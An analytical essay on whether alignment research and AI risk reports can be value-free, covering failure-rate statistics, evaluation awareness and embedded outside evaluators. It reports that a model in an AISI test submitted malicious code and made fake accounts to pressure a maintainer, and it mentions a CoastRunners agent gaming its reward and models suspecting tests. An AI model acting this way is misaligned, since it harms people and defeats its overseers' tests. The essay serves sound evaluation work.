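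### Test reports and design decisions

The ideal can govern engineers' factual reports even when the stakes are high. If one of the footbridge's rods breaks at 35 tons, the engineer must not omit that result because the town is impatient for the bridge. She also must not report that the other rods broke at 40 tons, when they broke at 50, because she wants the town to pay for thicker ones. The same rule covers tests for side effects and statements about whether a design meets a given code. Breaking the rule for a good cause also tends to defeat the cause. Elliott reports that he and Greg Lusk answer people who fear that practical aims will corrupt science by arguing that those who neglect accuracy usually lose the reliability that made science useful for their aims. For engineers, the consequences can be immediate, because a bridge can't carry more than its rods can hold, whatever the report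 says.

The ideal does not determine what engineers should build, which side effects they should look for or how large a safety factor they should require, and it does not justify calling a bridge "safe" without naming a standard. Niiniluoto wants citizens to debate the goals of technology democratically and experts to establish the facts. Some governments have set up offices to help with this, such as the US Office of Technology Assessment (1974 to 1995). But no office or building code can cover every choice in a new design, so engineers will have to make some of these judgments themselves. If a client asks for a safety factor of 1.5 and the engineer thinks this puts too many lives at risk, she can refuse to approve the design without changing any of the numbers in her test report.

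## What a defensible ideal would ask of AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as intended and in accordance with acceptable values. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines alignment more narrowly in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), as a model reliably acting as intended and respecting the limits people give it. Like the footbridge engineers, alignment researchers work toward a purpose and then have to say whether the result is good enough. But their purposes are much vaguer, and the company that wants to sell the system often pays for the research.

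### Whether the values can wait

Some researchers think they can solve the technical problem first and choose the values later. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes two examples. Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their approach was neutral between ethical outlooks, provided people supplied enough feedback. Collin Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody needs to settle hard questions about human values before aligning a model well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes".

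The philosopher Iason Gabriel calls this view the "simple thesis". His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the technical and normative parts of the problem are interrelated, because a training method may suit some moral theories better than others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Utilitarianism has a similar structure, since its goal is to produce the greatest total happiness. Rights are harder to express as a reward. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system gains one point for each patient treated and loses ten for each breach of privacy. It will breach a patient's privacy whenever doing so lets it treat more than ten extra patients. If a programmer raised the penalty to a thousand points, the system would still breach privacy to treat more than a thousand extra patients, whereas a right would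 rule out the trade.

Gabriel also considers systems that infer what people value from how they behave. Someone still has to decide whose behavior to use, and people often behave badly, so the data cannot determine what the system ought to do.

Gabriel claims only that methods may influence which values a system can have, and he keeps one part of the simple thesis, that AI should be compatible with many outlooks, as a design goal. Companies have since begun to train models on written principles, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Written principles make rules easier to state, although a model may still break them, so training methods may favor utilitarianism less than they did in 2020. The simple thesis is most plausible for limits that nearly everyone accepts. People of any politics can agree that a coding assistant should not delete a company's files without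 permission, and a researcher can test for this regardless of her own values. The thesis is much less plausible for a chatbot that discusses abortion.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a problem of governance. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there, and he wants institutions to keep renegotiating the answer. Value-free reporting is still possible on this view, because once someone has said whose standard applies, whether the system meets it is a factual question, as with technical norms in engineering.

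### What 94 papers took values to be

Researchers who postpone choosing values can at least say what they are using in the meantime. Smart and colleagues found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, most of them about training models on human feedback. They kept the 94 that dealt centrally with aligning AI with values. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 91 percent did not specify whose values they meant. Eighty-two percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by recording which of two answers a person or another AI model chose. A preference can be a poor guide to a value, since someone who values honesty may still pick the more flattering answer.

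Some of this was likely given the sample, because papers that cite work on human feedback tend to use preferences. The exact percentages are also uncertain. The annotators agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people who each said no to a random 79 percent of the papers would agree about 67 percent of the time. The general pattern is still believable, and one of the four original papers shows how easily researchers could do better. The paper states that its model was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

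### Choosing problems and defining failure

Alignment researchers may use their values to choose problems, as other scientists do. One who fears a catastrophe might study whether models sabotage human oversight, and another might study whether models insult people. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li 2023) argues that ethical values also affect the choice of tasks for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Popular benchmarks influence what other researchers work on. A company that tests its model thoroughly for sabotage, but never tests whether it manipulates lonely users, could report only true results and still have no grounds for calling the model safe.

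People use words like "misaligned" and "cheating" both to describe an AI system and to blame it. Gabriel mentions a system trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The system went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It cheated if cheating means departing from what the designers wanted, but not if it means breaking a rule of the game.

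The same problem arose in a much more serious case. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this.

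Suppose a model attacks someone in 40 of 1,000 runs, and in 30 of those it reasons that the target is not real. The rate of misalignment is 1 percent if "misaligned" means knowingly attacking real people, and 4 percent if it means exceeding the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Their reason is factual. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation was a poor excuse. Researchers can still publish both rates, and concern for the victims should not change either one.

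### From 3,000 clean trials to "low risk"

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks and it never takes an unauthorized action. If the trials are independent and the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 0.05 when p is 0.1 percent. A model with a higher failure rate would pass every trial less than 5 percent of the time, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. To bring this limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

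The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. It would fail if the testers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each and the model did the same thing every time it met a given scenario. It would also fail if the model recognized 96 percent of the trials as tests and always behaved well in those.

| What the 3,000 trials were like | Trials that count | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
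|---|---|---|
| Independent and similar to real use | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 96 percent recognized as tests | 120 | 2.5% |
| 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times | 30 | 10% |

Even the best of these results does not establish that the risk is low. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures a day. A company could reasonably call this low if each failure is a badly formatted spreadsheet, but not if each one deletes a hospital's records. As with the threshold for calling a chemical harmful, the verdict depends on the consequences of error as well as on the evidence.

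Anthropic had to make a harder judgment of this kind in November 2026, when it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the assessment as an update to an earlier one. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, Anthropic expressed likelihoods in words. It called unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior "very unlikely", and said that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If these phrases meant 2 percent and 60 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route could be as high as 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent, which few people would call low. Anthropic may have had much smaller numbers in mind, but readers need those numbers to judge the risk.

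In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not contradict Anthropic's rating, which was a verdict about risk, because UK AISI described a weakness in only one kind of evidence for such verdicts. In August, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

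A model can also suspect a test without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for another recent model. But cheema complains that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The direction matters because Mythos 5 behaved badly while reasoning that its targets were part of a test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better in the replayed scenario. Their training may have improved, or they may have noticed the evaluation.

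The UK finding therefore weakens the support for "low" without supporting "high". Testers could learn more by giving a model the same tasks with more or fewer signs that it is being tested, and they could publish the failure rate for each version.

Other people then use the verdict. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, argues that machine-learning researchers should answer for what they claim about their results as well as for the results themselves. For example, a team might report that its system detects misinformation with 95 percent accuracy and add that it will reduce moderators' work. The second claim could be false even if others reproduce the first. Calling a model "aligned" likewise claims much more than reporting no failures in 3,000 trials. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that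 its training method was value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

### Five demands

The philosophers in this debate mostly wrote about fields such as toxicology and climate science. Five demands on alignment research can be inferred from their positions. The philosophers did not propose these demands themselves, although Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li already ask benchmark designers to consider and document their values.

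- **Name the target.** Researchers should say whose instructions, preferences or principles a system should follow, and define terms like "cheating" before counting cases. This follows from the work on mixed claims.
- **Let others apply their own thresholds.** Researchers should report the number of trials and failures, how the tests differed from real use, and a range for the risk. This is Jeffrey's advice about the polio vaccine.
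- **Never let a hoped-for answer fix the finding.** Douglas and the defenders of the value-free ideal agree on this.
- **Disclose interests.** The bisphenol A studies show why readers need to know who paid for the research and who would lose by a bad result.
- **Open claims to outside critics.** Longino's four conditions add that researchers must respond to the criticism.

Both defenders and critics of the value-free ideal could accept all five. Critics could accept them because researchers may still weigh the consequences of error when they reach a conclusion, as long as readers can see the evidence and reach a different one.

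A dispute over Anthropic's August report shows why the figures matter. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement could be true and still leave readers unable to tell how close the company was to that threshold.

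### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The evaluators have published some of their terms, including in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo Research.

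| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with selected models and tests |
| What the company may keep out of the report | Any non-public information (in the November report) | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
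| What the evaluators may disclose | Whether their findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected their conclusions |

The arrangements are fairly clear about what will be studied. For instance, Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the people and systems that control them, a much more specific question than whether the models are safe.

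They do worst at letting others apply their own thresholds. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. A defender of value freedom can accept such secrecy because it limits what people publish, not what they infer. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But outsiders cannot check how the evidence supports the conclusions. METR's work began in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may reveal more.

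OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models leaves a larger gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay to fix a security flaw is reasonable, but if the company releases the model in the meantime, customers will have to decide without the report whether to use it.

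Apollo Research's terms come close to the rule against hoped-for answers, since OpenAI may not request a redaction just because it dislikes a finding. But embarrassing evidence about a company's models is often also confidential. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report a refusal to confirm. Transluce can appeal disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its complete findings. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. On paper, these evaluators are better protected than a federal toxicologist whose report a political appointee can correct.

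Disclosure of interests is mixed. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic, though it used free computing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

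OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who object that assessors can speak freely only with approved employees and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The companies still choose their critics and decide what they see, so the two sides lack the equal authority that Longino requires. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also points to the need for tests that others can repeat. Anyone with access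 to a released model could then check part of the work without an invitation.

### Too weak or too slow

One objection is that these demands are too weak for companies with so much at stake. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to word its findings gently. And a company could meet all five demands, publish figures showing serious danger, and release the model anyway.

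This is correct, because the demands govern what researchers claim, not what companies do. Preventing a dangerous release takes a regulator with the power to forbid it, as a building authority can close an unsafe bridge. But the regulator would also need honest figures. It could require companies to provide them and to give evaluators access that the companies cannot withdraw.

Another objection is that meeting these demands takes too long when companies release new models every few months. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Its review of the August report concerned models that Anthropic had in mid-July but did not appear until November 5, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

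Most of the delay comes from outside criticism. Defining "cheating", stating the number of trials and disclosing who paid take little extra work. When waiting would do harm, researchers can act on less evidence if they say so. A team rushing to fix a dangerous flaw might run 300 independent trials instead of 3,000, and report that finding no failures puts the failure rate below about 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Outside evaluators could save time by starting during training, before the company has a finished model it is eager to release.
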